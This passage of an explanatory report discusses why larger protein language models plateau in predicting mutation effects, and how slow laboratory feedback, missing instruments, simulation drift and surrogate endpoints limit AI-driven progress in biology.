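| Model family | Parameters of better models | Parameters of larger models that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million | 3 billion and 15 billion |
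| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also finds a bend at about 650 million parameters in ESM2. A review by Rogozhnikov (2026) cites an analysis by Pascal Notin that puts the plateau at about one billion parameters and the decline after five billion. Much simpler methods that combine a protein's three-dimensional shape with a comparison of its relatives outperform the billion-parameter models.

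Hou and colleagues argue that the largest models predict the effects of mutations poorly because they are overconfident. If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 99.9%, the other 19 share the remaining 0.1%, so every mutation looks very harmful. A model that has learned nothing gives all 20 the same probability, so every mutation looks harmless. In experiments on PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, about a fifth of mutations were harmful. An ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced this pattern, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion. Across many proteins, predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acids a probability of around 30%.

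Other researchers think the problem is the data. *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution* (2026) argues that a protein's fitness depends on what somebody wants from it. A mutation may make an enzyme more stable but slower, and a model can't learn from natural sequences which of the two an experimenter cares about. *AI for Biologists* (2026) adds that language has a shared grammar and a stable vocabulary, whereas biological data vary with species, scale and experimental conditions.

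Training on more protein sequences has had mixed results. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Performance dipped between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained a billion sequences. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, however, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't yet run out of useful data.

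Laboratory measurements helped much more. The best of the 14 models averaged 0.38 without them. A simple method that also learned from measurements of 10% of the mutations reached 0.52. This comparison somewhat favors the simple method, because the training and test mutations could affect the same position in the protein. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern with stronger models. The best model without measurements scored 0.597, and scores rose to 0.686 with 5% of the mutations measured and 0.825 with half of them measured.

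The plateau therefore limits what one kind of score can show when a model has learned only from natural sequences. It isn't a ceiling on the task itself, unlike irreducible loss in text prediction. Size may even become useful again once measurements are available. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, which introduced the ProGen3 models of up to 46 billion parameters, found that the larger ones improved more when researchers tuned them on laboratory data. There must still be a ceiling above these scores, because the measurements contain errors that no model could predict.

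### When results arrive slowly

Laboratory measurements take time, and more intelligence can't make cells grow much faster. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much more can be achieved by adding intelligence alone, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land. The returns are low when something else is scarce, such as data, time for experiments or permission to run them. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei still expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because intelligence can find ways around many of these obstacles.

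Gautam Mukunda, who teaches at the Yale School of Management, is more sceptical. He argues in The Korea Times that AI has gained most in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because results there are fast and clear. In ten years, a programmer whose tests take a minute could run over five million in a row, while a cancer researcher whose trials take five years could run two. Mukunda expects AI's power to stop climbing as it runs out of fields with quick feedback. This assumes that the speed of feedback in other fields is fixed, which isn't always true.

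Testing already seems to be falling behind. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for people who fund science. However, a backlog can grow without scientists testing fewer ideas, and a longer one gives them more to choose from, which helps if they or their models can identify the promising ideas.

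Some experiments are impossible with present instruments. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, explains that biologists can watch three or four glowing proteins in a living cell, or measure the activity of thousands of genes after breaking the cell open. They can't follow thousands of variables in one living cell from second to second. Plesa thinks this lack of instruments limits biology more than a lack of ideas does. Better instruments could lift this limit, and AI might help design them.

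A better model can also extract more information from each experiment. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain microbe, each test takes a year, and a laboratory can run ten tests at a time. Testing the chemicals separately could take 103 years. Another design gives each chemical its own ten-digit binary label and tests ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Each mixture contains every chemical whose label has a one in that position. After a year, the ten results give the label of the chemical that kills the microbe. This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with one another. No design could always succeed with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

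Simulation can replace some experiments. In *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), researchers used an AI weather model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial climate, more than anyone could have collected from real weather. They then trained a second model on this data to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. Its forecasts improved as the amount of artificial data grew, and after some adjustment to real conditions, they were about as good as those of the leading European system.

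But a simulation can depart from reality. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. The runs that failed blew up, drifted, or lost the seasonal cycle. Meteorologists can spot such faults by comparing the runs with decades of detailed records. Biologists have no comparable record of what happens inside a living cell, so they would find it harder to tell when a simulated cell had gone wrong.

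Researchers who can't simulate the outcome they care about often measure a substitute that gives results sooner. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. A test could show within days that the drugs suppressed them. In 1989 a large trial found that patients who took two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients who took a placebo. An AI trained on the quick test would have learned to recommend the drugs, and only the slow trial could have corrected it.
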